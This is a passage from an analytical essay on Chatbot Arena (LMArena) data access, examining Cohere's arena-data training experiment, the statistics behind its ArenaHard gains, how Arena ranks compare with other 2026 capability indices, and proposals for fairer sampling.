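If the opponent had been weaker, so that the version without arena data beat it half the time, the same gain of 204 points would have raised the win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. Against a much stronger opponent, it might have raised the win rate from 5% to 15%, a relative gain of almost 200%. The model would have improved by the same amount in every case, so the 112% figure, though arithmetically correct, depends as much on Llama's strength as on the value of arena data.

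Most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples, which brought 154 points, while the next 66,000 brought only 50. Cohere's records contain enough single-message prompts to supply 50,000 in about six weeks, and the public dataset of July 2025 holds nearly three times that number. If the gain came from the prompts, a fairly small provider could obtain most of it, and a university group could do so from public data.

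Singh and colleagues conclude instead that the true advantage could be larger, because they think some proprietary models may have trained on five to ten times as much arena data as the models in their experiment. That is possible, but they did not train a model on that much data, and the later examples helped less than the earlier ones, which is a reason to doubt that the gain would keep growing in proportion to the data.

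The size of the gain also depends on what the arena data replaced. Every version was trained on the same total number of examples, so the 70% version included only about 50,000 examples from Cohere's collection instead of 166,000. Some of the examples removed were in other languages, which are of little use on an English test, so replacing them with English conversations from any source would probably have helped. But the 70% version also lost examples of mathematics and code, which hard prompts often require. A real provider would add arena data to its collection rather than removing two thirds of the collection to make room, so the experiment may overestimate or underestimate that provider's gain.

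### Chance and the single run per mix

A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is about two percentage points for all three versions. The gap of 19.2 points between no arena data and 30% is more than six times the standard error of the difference, and the gap of 26.4 points between none and 70% is nine times as large. The luck of which prompts the test happened to include cannot explain either of them.

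The gap between the 30% and 70% versions is less secure. It is 7.2 points, or 2.3 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time if the two versions were equally good. (This treats the two win rates as independent. The versions answered the same prompts, which usually makes a comparison somewhat more precise.)

These calculations leave out random variation in training. Two runs on the same mix would give slightly different models, for example because the training examples come in a different order. Singh and colleagues trained only one model per mix, so they could not measure this variation. For the 26.4-point gap to be unremarkable, scores from repeated runs would need a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which seems far too much for models with the same starting point and data. For the 7.2-point gap, a standard deviation of 2.6 points would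 be enough. So the experiment shows fairly clearly that some data from the Arena pool was better than none, but it does not establish that 70% was better than 30%.

### Who wrote the answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs answers as well as prompts, and a model learns a great deal from the answers. Singh and colleagues describe the Arena pool only as samples from Arena battles and do not state who wrote its answers, in the main text or in the appendices on their data and extra tests. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because a small model can improve a lot by imitating a stronger one, whatever the prompts are.

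Cohere had several possible sources of training data. The battles that the Arena had shared with it contain complete conversations, so they include answers from rival companies' models as well as its own. A public set of about 106,000 battles from the summer of 2024 also includes models from many providers. Cohere's API records were larger still, but it could have stored only its own models' answers with those prompts. Singh and colleagues could also have kept only the prompts and had another model write new answers.

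Which model wrote the training answers affects what the result means for unequal access. If the gain came from imitating models such as GPT-4o or Claude, a provider could not reproduce it with a large collection of API prompts alone, because those prompts arrive without rivals' answers. The provider would need shared or public battle records, or permission to use a strong model as a teacher. If Cohere's larger models wrote the answers, the experiment resembles what a provider could do with its own logs, but a group without a larger model of its own could not copy the method, however many prompts it had.

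An older experiment with data from the same website suggests that it matters a good deal which model wrote the training answers. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from the Arena and from the same team's demonstration site. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on open models' answers that users had voted for. The first copy, which learned from stronger models, did better. It still did slightly worse than Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. In that comparison, at least, prompts from the Arena's site had no visible advantage over ordinary chat. However, Zheng and colleagues did not test the models on Arena prompts, so they could have missed an advantage specific to the Arena.

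Another early result shows that a model can do fairly well on ArenaHard without training on Arena prompts. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) describes training base models on instruction-free text from a stronger "teacher" model. With 300,000 such texts, Llama 3 8B reached a win rate of 33.28% on ArenaHard, considerably higher than with 80,000. This figure is not comparable with Cohere's 49.9% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the usual opponent on ArenaHard is an early version of GPT-4, which is much stronger. A Llama 3 70B fine-tuned this way still lagged behind the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Even so, the result suggests that some of the gain in Cohere's experiment could well have come from good answers rather than from knowing what Arena users ask.

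Training two more versions of Cohere's model would have separated these explanations. One could have used Arena prompts with new answers from whichever source supplied the answers in Cohere's private collection. The other could have used prompts from a different chatbot, with answers from the same models as in the Arena pool. If only the version with Arena prompts had improved, the prompts would explain the gain. If both had improved equally, the cause would more likely be conversational data in general, which Cohere's collection of mathematics, code and multilingual tasks may have lacked.

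### ArenaHard as a stand-in for the Arena

LMArena rejected the claim that arena data had produced a 112% gain "in Chatbot Arena". It pointed out that the gain was measured on ArenaHard, a static set of 500 items that uses a language model to judge answers and involves no human labels. It concluded that the experiment did not support any claim about the Arena itself.

In their abstract, Singh and colleagues reported the 112% as a gain on ArenaHard and did not claim that Arena results had doubled. They kept that wording in the NeurIPS version. But in the introduction to the original paper they also wrote that training on arena data can improve a model's ranking significantly, and they did not measure any ranking in the experiment. LMArena was therefore right to object to extending the ArenaHard result to the leaderboard, though in its summary it attributed a somewhat stronger claim to Singh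 and colleagues than they made in the abstract.

The main arguments for using ArenaHard are that the Arena's own team published it, that its prompts come from Arena users, and that its results have correlated with the Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6%, as well as earlier research in which AI judges' verdicts agreed well with people's. Using an AI judge also lets researchers compare the three versions under identical conditions. The Arena has since used a similar correlation to support AutoEval.

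A correlation across models shows that models that do well on one test usually do well on the other. Most of that correlation comes from large differences between models. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 on both tests, and on almost any other. The correlation does not show that a particular change to one model will have the same effect on both test scores.

Suppose 21 models are spaced 20 points apart, from 200 points below the average to 200 above, and each model scores the same on ArenaHard as on the Arena. The developer of the middle model then finds a way to please ArenaHard's AI judge that human voters don't care about, so the model gains 100 points on ArenaHard and none on the Arena. The correlation between the two tests across the 21 models is still 0.985. So a correlation as high as the one Singh and colleagues cite can occur even when one model's gain on ArenaHard does not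 raise its Arena score at all.

A gain might fail to carry over for several reasons. An AI judge may favour long or neatly formatted answers more strongly than people do, or it may favour answers that resemble its own. If GPT-4o or a related model had written some of the answers in the Arena pool, fine-tuning would have taught Cohere's model to write more like GPT-4o, which was also the judge. Singh and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that AI judges have biases which human voting can reduce. They do not report the length of the three versions' answers or the result with a different judge, either of which would have helped to rule out bias in the judge.

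ArenaHard's prompts also differ from the Arena's. Its makers selected prompts that demand specialist knowledge or problem-solving, and deliberately left out the Arena's many non-English prompts, greetings and simple requests. The 70% version had trained on the fewest examples from Cohere's multilingual collection, so it might have gained less on the Arena's full mix of languages, unless the Arena pool contained enough multilingual prompts to compensate. However, arena data might help more on the simple requests, where style may matter more.

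Some ArenaHard prompts may also have been in the training data. Singh and colleagues call ArenaHard a held-out set, but they do not describe checking whether its prompts appeared in the Arena pool, and Arena users repeat questions. This overlap is unlikely to explain much of the result. About 7% of December's prompts recurred in January. If the pool had contained the same share of ArenaHard's prompts, and the model had won every one of those comparisons, its win rate would have risen by about five points, but it actually rose by 26.

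LMArena's complaint about the number of prompts is its weakest, since 500 are plenty to detect a gap of this size. The AI judge is a more serious problem, which Cohere could have addressed by entering the three fine-tuned versions in live battles, where it already had private models in February and March 2025. A few hundred human votes for each version would have been enough to tell a gain of 200 Arena points from no gain. Singh and colleagues may have wanted to spare the volunteers' time, which is why they used only two copies in their test with identical models.

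Even if all 204 points did carry over, it would be wrong to expect a leading provider to gain nearly that much. The version without arena data was a base model given a short, untuned round of fine-tuning, and it lost more than three quarters of its comparisons with a small chat model. The companies at the top of the leaderboard have far larger collections of conversations and paid raters' judgements, and their models already answer ordinary requests well. The experiment does not measure how much another million Arena prompts would add to such models. But scores at the top are so close that even a tenth of the measured gain could move a model several places.

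### Overfitting or better conversation

Singh and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of overfitting, which they define as strong performance on familiar inputs combined with worse performance on unfamiliar ones. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues use the slightly more cautious phrase "overfitting risk". The evidence for worse performance on unfamiliar inputs comes from MMLU, where scores were 66.5% without arena data, 64.4% with 30% arena data and 65.9% with 70%.

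These differences are small and do not grow with the amount of arena data. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points. The 70% version scored 0.6 points below the version without arena data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 30% version's drop of 2.1 points is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but each mix was trained only once, so the drop may reflect random variation in training. If arena data were damaging the model's general ability, the 70% version should have done worst.

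Singh and colleagues describe the MMLU result inconsistently. The main text reports a "clear divergence" and a slight decline, while the appendix says that all three models achieved very similar scores. The appendix's description fits the figures better. The MMLU result therefore shows that arena data did not improve the model's knowledge of academic subjects, but it does not show that the model's gain on ArenaHard came with worse results elsewhere.

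MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain was specific to the Arena. A model gains most of the knowledge it needs for MMLU when the base model is trained, before fine-tuning begins. A short round of fine-tuning may make it much more helpful without teaching it any more chemistry or law. If Singh and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on conversations from an unrelated chatbot, its MMLU score might have stayed just as flat, so the flat score is weak evidence of overfitting to the Arena.

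A better outside test would use open-ended requests from somewhere other than the Arena, with the same judge and the same opponent. If the gain there were also about 200 points, arena data would have made the model better at conversation generally, whereas a gain of 20 points would mean that most of the improvement was specific to the Arena. The study has no such test, so its conclusion that arena data brings little benefit beyond the Arena depends on MMLU alone.

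The model improved on prompts it had not seen before, apart from any accidental overlap, so it generalised, though only to other prompts from the same source. This kind of generalisation is useful to a provider that wants to rise on the leaderboard, because next month's users will submit prompts that are mostly new but come from the same distribution.

*Arena Learning* (2024), an experiment from the time of Llama 3, suggests that training for arena-style contests need not be so narrow. It replaced the human voters with an AI judge and used simulated battles between models to produce new training data over several rounds. The data became more difficult each round because the method selected tasks on which the model was still weak.

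WizardLM-β-7B, which is the same size as Cohere's model, improved from 8.2% to 34.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test with an AI judge, which also corrects for answer length. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of fixed tests that included MMLU, rose from 57.75 to 68.08. The model therefore improved on questions with right and wrong answers as well as in simulated battles. However, it started out weak, and several rounds of any sensible training might have raised both scores.

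The AlpacaEval result is a relative gain of 317%, nearly three times the figure from Cohere's experiment, and it required no votes from Arena users. On the Arena's scale, it would be worth roughly 300 points. It is also a reason to be careful with AI judges. On this test, the small model came close to Llama 3 70B Instruct, which is ten times its size. It may really have been that good at ordinary requests, but it had also been trained on AI verdicts for several rounds before another AI scored it.

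If simulated battles work well, they reduce the advantage of providers that receive many real ones. A laboratory without access to Arena votes could simulate its own battles and would need real prompts mainly to keep them close to what users ask. It would still need strong models to supply good answers and enough computing power to run the battles, so the method would help a medium-sized company more than a university group.

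### What developers have disclosed

The experiment gave Cohere the most detailed public record of any provider on training with arena data, although Cohere trained these three models for research, not for release. The best-known disclosure about a released model comes from Google, whose Gemma team stated in the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) that it had used the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not the answers, in the later stages of training.

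Google evidently considered the prompts useful even without their answers. It could generate better answers with its own larger models, which a small laboratory often cannot do. But anyone who accepted the dataset's licence could have used the same public prompts. The disclosure does not show that Google trained Gemma 2 on the prompts it received privately through its API. It also does not show how much the public prompts contributed to the model's Arena score, because the report gives no comparison with a version trained without them.

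Later work with released votes has mostly had a different purpose. The *mR3* judges, for example, do not compete on the leaderboard. A good judge can help a developer train a better chat model, but that is a further step with uncertain results, and a judge's accuracy cannot be converted into Arena points.

One of the Arena's own image generators reached second place in live votes. This suggests, more strongly than an ArenaHard score does, that training on Arena preferences can help a model do well with real Arena voters, at least for images, though the votes were only part of the training.

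## Arena ranks compared with other measures of capability

If access to Arena data drives the rankings, a company that receives a fifth of that data should rank higher on the Arena than its models' results in coding, science or office work would suggest.

Comparing Arena ranks with other measures of capability can only detect benefits that are specific to the Arena. If Arena data improves a model's results on all tests, its Arena rank won't look too high relative to the other measures.

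### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and published its weights in April 2025. It had entered a different version, an experimental chat model, on the Arena, where it reached second place. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged after criticism from users that it had optimised the Arena version for the benchmark. The version without this tuning did much worse when Meta submitted it.

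Meta produced both versions at about the same time and had the same arena data available for each, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap between them. The versions differed in their tuning and in Meta's choice among its many private variants. The case shows that tuning for Arena voters can lift a model well above the rank it would otherwise have, but not how much data the tuning required. A company with a tenth of Meta's data might have managed the same.

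The released Maverick also ranked low on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking based on human votes, which placed it joint 25th in a table from early 2026. Most of the models above it were newer, but OpenAI's o3, also from April 2025, was 22nd. So the Arena does not seem to have ranked the released version unusually low.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla and OpenAI, wrote that a Gemini model had ranked first on the Arena by a wide margin but did worse in his own use, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had tried, ranked much lower. The Decoder also quotes him complaining that small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top.

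This is one person's experience, and benchmarks don't clearly support it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024 scores 132.7 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130.0, though Gemini's interval, 128.5 to 133.8, includes Claude's score. If Karpathy meant that Gemini, the index puts the two models in the same order as the Arena, but doesn't necessarily support the size of Gemini's lead there.

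### Seven models in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes an Intelligence Index that does not use Arena votes. The table compares the index's scores from 7 September 2026 with an excerpt of the text Arena ranking of 5–11 October, reproduced by IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not in that excerpt, so its Arena position comes from Mehr News (2026), an Iranian news agency that reported the Arena's August results.

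| Model | Provider and licence | Intelligence Index | Text Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, proprietary | 53 | 6th, 1,501 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, proprietary | 53 | below 10th, at most 1,494 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, proprietary | 50 | 4th, 1,504 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, proprietary | 48 | 9th, 1,494 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, proprietary | 47 | 18th, 1,482 (19 August) |
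| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, own licence | 42–47 | 16th, 1,488 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, MIT | 42–47 | 27th, 1,478 |

(The ranges for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 follow from their places in the index's order. For some models the Arena and the index also used different settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers.)

The two models with published weights are near the bottom on both measures, so the proprietary models as a group show no obvious advantage specific to the Arena. Only OpenAI's models do worse with Arena voters than the index would suggest. Astra shares first place on the index with Fable 5.1 and is five points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3, yet both of those models were in the Arena's top ten and Astra was not. Sol matched or beat Kimi K3 on the index but scored six points lower on the Arena, though the two Arena scores are from different months.

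Seven models are too few for firm conclusions, and the index itself changes. In July, Fable 5 scored 60 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By September, after changes to the tests, they scored 50 and 47. The gap had grown from one point to three, although neither provider had released anything new under those names.

The index also tests different tasks from the Arena. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and consists mainly of English text. Arena prompts come in many languages and include many greetings. A model can therefore rank higher on one than on the other without any advantage in data.

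Results for OpenAI are similar on SuperCLUE, a Chinese test suite that covers agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, handling very long texts, following exact instructions and avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In the November 2026 results, reported in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.62 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol second with 71.76. On the text Arena that month, Argon was second with 1,522 points. The tenth model had 1,497, according to the mid-November edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and GPT-6.1 Sol was not in the top ten. If the Arena ranked GPT-6.1 Sol that week, it trailed Argon by at least 25 points.

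Further down the rankings, Xiaomi is a different kind of counterexample, because its model did better with Arena voters than on SuperCLUE even though the company was not one of the four that received most of the arena data in the 2025 count. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 34.57 on SuperCLUE, far below GLM-5.3's 50.66, but scored two points higher than GLM-5.3 on the October Arena.

### OpenAI outside the top ten

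OpenAI had the largest data share in the count by Singh and colleagues, at 20.4% of all appearances. On 12 October 2026 it had no model in the text top ten, where Anthropic had seven places, Google two and Meta one. OpenAI's best model had also been outside the top ten in August, at 18th. In the last week of November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Google in the first three places, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in the other six.

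OpenAI ranked higher a year earlier. Tekiano's *Classement des meilleurs modèles d'IA en novembre 2025* (2025) lists GPT-5.1 fifth in that month's top ten and GPT-4.5, released that February, still ninth. So OpenAI fell in the ranking during 2026, while other tests continued to place it near the top. Artificial Analysis reported on 17 November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place on its index.

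A shortage of votes does not explain Astra's absence in October. IT之家 also reproduced the Arena's coding ranking, in which models had about a quarter as many votes as in the overall text ranking. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,233 coding votes and 4,892 overall, while Kimi K3 had 7,775 and 30,351. Astra had 2,424 coding votes, which suggests it had more than 9,000 overall, well above Argon's total.

In that coding ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol was eighth and Astra ninth. Astra was second on the front-end board, where models build web pages, and third on the agent board. According to Mehr News, the agent board measures whether a model completes tasks and recovers from tool errors, so it depends less on which answer a reader prefers. OpenAI took the first three places for generated images, and its third-placed model scored 49 points higher than the best model from any other company. OpenAI can evidently win over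 Arena voters, but its language models do relatively better on code than in general conversation.

One possible reason is that OpenAI did not try to optimise for the text Arena. It can learn from ChatGPT conversations, and it may care more about coding customers than about a public ranking. If it applied its 2023 promise not to train on API content to Arena requests, it could train on little of its large share of Arena data.

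The version of a model that a company enters may matter as much. In the *SEAL Showdown* table, OpenAI's chat version of GPT-5.2 was joint first, while the version set to medium reasoning was 11th. For GPT-5, the chat version was eighth and the medium version 24th. Human voters on a site other than the Arena thus strongly preferred OpenAI's chat versions. The two newest OpenAI entries in the Arena's October coding ranking were both set to maximum reasoning. If those were also its strongest entries in the overall ranking, OpenAI may simply not have entered a model that answers in its most popular style.

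The data shares may also have changed since the 2025 count, which ended in April 2025, well before OpenAI released its 2026 models. By November 2026, Anthropic had about a quarter of the votes among the hundred highest-scoring entries. This is consistent with data access raising ranks, if recent data matter most, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic attracting more votes because it had many strong models.

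Anthropic's models provide a better comparison, because they share a provider. In late November, Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1,503 points and the newer Opus 4.8 was 30th with 1,482. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 at the end of May, emphasising agentic coding and multi-step reasoning. By then it almost certainly had at least as much arena data as when it built Opus 4.6. Something other than access, probably the aims of the training, lowered the score by 21 points. That difference is not much smaller than the 26-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in August.

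Arena data may still have helped OpenAI, which might have ranked even lower without it. But the case counts against the stronger claim that a large past share of the data is enough to secure a place at the top.

### Thirteen points from second to tenth

In October, the models ranked 2nd to 10th scored between 1,507 and 1,494 points, and GPT-5.5, in 29th place, scored 1,477. A gain of 17 points would have brought it level with the tenth model. By the Arena's formula, a gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 52.4%. It is about a twelfth of the gain on ArenaHard from adding arena data in Cohere's training experiment.

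Because the scores are so close together, a small advantage from arena data could easily move a model twenty places, which makes unequal access a serious matter for anyone who reads the ranks. The closeness also makes OpenAI's absence from the top ten weaker evidence than it seems, because many influences can shift a score by 17 points. Astra could have been as little as seven points behind Fable 5.1, whose margin of error was six.

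The ranking also counts entries rather than companies or models. Anthropic's seven places in October belonged to five models, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each appeared in two settings. With one entry per model, GPT-5.5 would have moved up at least two places with the same score.

The top models may also score close together on other tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that the gap between the best models was shrinking and that doubts about the reliability of benchmarks were growing. As models become more alike in capability, other influences on the votes, including access to data, can have more effect on the rankings.

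### Correlations with other rankings

The highest published correlations with the Arena, above 0.98, come from ArenaHard and AutoEval, which the Arena's own team built from its users' prompts and votes. These correlations show that a cheaper test can reproduce the Arena's ranking. They are of little use for detecting whether a model is fitted to the Arena, because a model fitted to Arena users' prompts and preferences would score well on these tests too.

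A test from another source avoids this problem, but its correlation with the Arena depends heavily on which models take part. Suppose the correlation is r across all models, and a researcher then looks only at leading models whose Arena scores are spread u times as widely as the full list. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among the leaders is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

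Two tests can agree closely across the full list of models but only weakly on the order of the current top ten. If their scores correlate at r = 0.95 across the full list, and the spread of scores in the top ten is a tenth of the spread in the full list (u = 0.1), the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.29 within the top ten.

The *SEAL Showdown* makes a rough comparison possible. Six models in Tekiano's Arena list of November 2025 also appear in Scale AI's table in the same setting. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.55, and six models in random order would match at least that well about one time in seven. (Scale AI is not a neutral party, since it competes with the Arena for laboratories' money.)

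Unequal access to data cannot explain one pattern in the disagreements between the Arena and Scale AI's table. On the Arena, the "thinking" version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasons before it answers, ranked third and the plain version eighth. The thinking version of Opus 4.1 ranked seventh and the plain version tenth. In Scale AI's table the plain versions ranked higher, sixth against eighth for Sonnet and 12th against 14th for Opus. Anthropic had the same data when it entered both versions of each model, so the two groups of voters, or the questions they asked, must have differed. A second ranking by human voters would therefore not reproduce the Arena's order even if all providers had equal access.

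Fixed tests also have flaws. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the solutions were in their training data. If a provider ranks low on the Arena but scores high on benchmarks, its benchmark scores may therefore be inflated. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index reduces this risk because, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), it is the first version to rely mostly on private datasets. Google was the second-largest recipient in the 2025 count, and the top Arena rank of its best model matched its result on these mostly private tests. Gemini 4 Carbon took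 first place on the index in late October and led the text Arena in November.

Landgrebe and Smith suspect that preference rankings measure how well answers persuade typical users, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. They rely on published criticism, including the study by Singh and colleagues, and add no new data. The October boards fit part of their claim, since OpenAI did better where the task was to build or complete something. But Anthropic led the text ranking, if its seven places are counted together, and also held the first two places on the agent board, so pleasing voters and completing tasks are evidently correlated to some extent.

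### Scores adjusted for style

A provider with many votes can learn that users like longer answers, headings or lists, and can train its model to use them. LMArena therefore estimates the effect of style on votes. The usual way to do this is to add style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\xi_A - \xi_B) + \beta (s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here s is a measured feature of an answer, such as its length, and β is the effect of that feature, estimated jointly with the strengths ξ from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles with B, a lead of 35 points, and always writes answers twice as long as B's. If the votes on other models show that doubling the length alone raises a model's win rate from 50% to 53%, a gain of 21 points, A keeps an adjusted lead of 14 points. Its predicted win rate against B would be 52% if both wrote answers of equal length.

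Adjusting Arena scores for style could help test whether greater access to data raises a provider's ranking. If providers with large data shares have learned which formatting users prefer, their scores should fall more than those of other providers after this adjustment. An equal fall for all providers would suggest that they all know these preferences, which is plausible because anyone can learn from the public votes that length and formatting matter.

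Even after a correction for style, an Arena score is an imperfect measure of capability. The correction removes only the effects of features that someone has measured, so warmth, flattery or skill at the questions Arena users ask would still affect the adjusted score. It can also remove real quality, since an answer is sometimes longer because it explains more.

In 2026 the Arena added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings. Mehr News reports that the measure extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them. On the search board, answers contain almost ten such claims on average, and 88% of comparisons include at least one. If a provider's models won many votes but made more false claims than their rivals, that would be better evidence that the provider had tuned them to voters' taste than a gap between their Arena ranks and their ranks on an index that covers different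 tasks. The measure is less informative for greetings and creative writing, which contain few claims to check.

### Separating access from capability

Rich companies train stronger models, release more of them and can afford to run them for the Arena, so they collect more prompts. Their models would rank high even if Arena data did nothing to improve them. A simple correlation between data share and rank is therefore bound to be positive, and it cannot measure how much the data contributed.

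Rank also affects access to data, because under the September 2025 policy a provider's share of the data rose after it produced a good model. Raschka (2026), who records Intelligence Index scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that a difference in score cannot identify the design choice behind it, because training data, later tuning, tools and reasoning time all affect the result. The same factors affect Arena scores, so a difference in those scores cannot identify a design choice either.

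A regression could separate some of these influences. It would need at least the following terms:

$$R_i = \alpha_p + \tau_t + \beta \log_2 D_i + \gamma C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

R<sub>i</sub> is the Arena score of model i, and D<sub>i</sub> is the amount of Arena data its provider held before it finished training the model. This cutoff excludes votes the model later attracted by being good. C<sub>i</sub> is the model's capability on tests unrelated to the Arena. The constant α<sub>p</sub> accounts for lasting differences between providers, such as access to a popular chatbot's conversations, and τ<sub>t</sub> accounts for general progress over time. ε<sub>i</sub> covers everything else. The coefficient of interest, β, is the gain in Arena points from doubling the provider's Arena data.

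Because the formula compares each provider mainly with itself at other times, β can be estimated only if providers' data holdings grow at different rates. If a company doubled its budget and its arena data in the same year, the estimate would still mix the effects of the two. The formula also holds C<sub>i</sub> constant, so β excludes any benefit that arena data brings to a model's general capability.

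Measuring C<sub>i</sub> is the hardest part. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* includes a Progress Index that estimates general capability using item response theory, a method from educational testing that can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Epoch AI's index is another candidate, but both can have large errors. Epoch AI's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is wider than the 6.5-point gap between GPT-4 and the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro released eighteen months later.

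Errors in the test scores can make arena data appear to raise ratings even when it has no effect. Suppose that data has no effect, and that one standard deviation of true capability is worth 50 Arena points. Suppose also that capability and the logarithm of the data have a correlation of 0.7, and that four fifths of the variation in test scores reflects true capability. Ignoring the constants for provider and date, the regression would still attribute about 12 points to one standard deviation of data, because the data share is correlated with capability that the tests missed. That false effect is almost as large as the gap between second and tenth place in October.

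The number of independent cases is also small. Four companies had more than 60% of the appearances in the 2025 count. Models from one company share staff, methods and data, so the estimate of β would depend largely on a few companies. Including more Claude or Gemini versions would not add much independent evidence.

Outsiders also lack a good figure for D<sub>i</sub>. Public vote totals leave out much of the data a provider received, and they do not show whether the provider trained on it. A researcher using only these totals would be measuring the effect of appearing in many battles rather than the effect of learning from them.

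## Proposals for equal sampling or equal data

The Arena could make access to its data more equal without knowing how many points that data adds to a model's score. Singh and colleagues sent its organisers five proposals before publishing their study: make every private score public, cap the number of private variants, remove models evenly across licence classes, return to the 2024 sampling rule, and list all removals. An alternative proposal is to release all Arena data to everyone.

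### Sampling rules applied to ten invented models

Suppose the Arena has ten models from four providers. Alder, a large company, has four models, with scores of 1,500, 1,500, 1,460 and 1,420. Birch has three, with scores of 1,500, 1,420 and 1,420. Cedar, a start-up, has two and a university has one, all with scores of 1,420.

Under score-weighted sampling, let a model's share of appearances double with every 40 points. (LMArena never published how strongly its 2025 policy favoured high scores, so this figure is invented too.) Uniform sampling gives all ten models equal shares. Uncertainty-based sampling follows the 2024 rule, which draws a pair more often the fewer votes it has. Suppose two of the ten models are new. Pairs that include a new model have 100 votes each, all other pairs have 1,000, and the votes are equally scattered in every pair. The providers' data shares are then:

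| Provider | Models | Score-weighted | Uniform | Uncertainty: both new models are Alder's | Uncertainty: one is Alder's, one the university's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 55% | 40% | 63% | 44% |
| Birch | 3 | 30% | 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Cedar | 2 | 10% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| University | 1 | 5% | 10% | 6% | 25% |

Uniform sampling removes the extra data that Alder gets for its high scores, but Alder still receives four times as much data as the university because it has four times as many models.

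Uncertainty-based sampling also ignores scores, but it gives more data to newly launched models. If Alder has just launched both new models, it receives 63% of the data, more than under score-weighted sampling. This advantage shrinks as votes come in. After about 24,000 more battles, the new models' pairs would have 1,000 votes each, and each new model's share would have fallen from 25% to about 13%. But a company that launches a model every month would get this temporary boost twelve times as often as a university that launches one a year. Singh and colleagues recommend the 2024 rule because it would not simply favour large proprietary providers, but that is true only of how the rule treats each model, not of how much data a provider receives across all its models.

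To give the four providers equal data, the Arena would need to set a quota of 25% for each. The university's only model would then have to take part in half of all battles.

### Caps, removals and published rates

Singh and colleagues suggest that a provider might test at most three private variants at a time, but elsewhere in the paper they propose a cap for each model launch. With a limit on simultaneous tests, a company could still try 27 variants in nine rounds of three and collect prompts in every round. A cap per launch would prevent this if the Arena defined a launch strictly. Singh and colleagues want the cap to apply to the whole provider because outsiders cannot check the size or type of a model behind an API.

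A cap of three variants per launch would reduce the benefit of luck. If a provider tests 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest score will on average be about 22 points too high. With three variants, it will be about nine points too high. The cap would do less to equalise data, since Cohere collected 19.4% of the Arena's prompts with just three variants. It also would not limit the number of public models a provider can have.

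Publishing every private score would show readers how many attempts came before a high score. Singh and colleagues also want providers to disclose how many variants they have already tested. Disclosure would make selective reporting visible, but it would not change who receives the prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes retiring the bottom 30% of models in each licence class once the rankings have converged. Applied once to the 243 models in the paper's count, this would have left about 170, of which 49% were proprietary, compared with about 63% of the models actually still active in spring 2025. Removing the same share from each class would therefore have helped open models as a group, but not necessarily small providers. Meta's models would compete for places in the open-weight class, and a university's weak model could still be among the first removed.

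Keeping so many models active would also leave fewer votes for each. With 170 models and uniform sampling, each would take part in 1.2% of battles, compared with 5.3% if only 38 were active. A new model would take more than four times as long to collect its first 1,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues also ask the Arena to publish, perhaps every quarter, which models it tested and how often each model faced each opponent. They report that the Arena committed in a December 2024 policy to a consistent sampling rate across models. In the data they scraped starting the next month, the highest daily rates ranged from 3% to 34%. Published rates would let outsiders check such a commitment without scraping the site, which the Arena's terms now forbid. Providers that received little data could use the figures to prove it, although publishing them would not make the shares more equal.

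### Releasing all arena data

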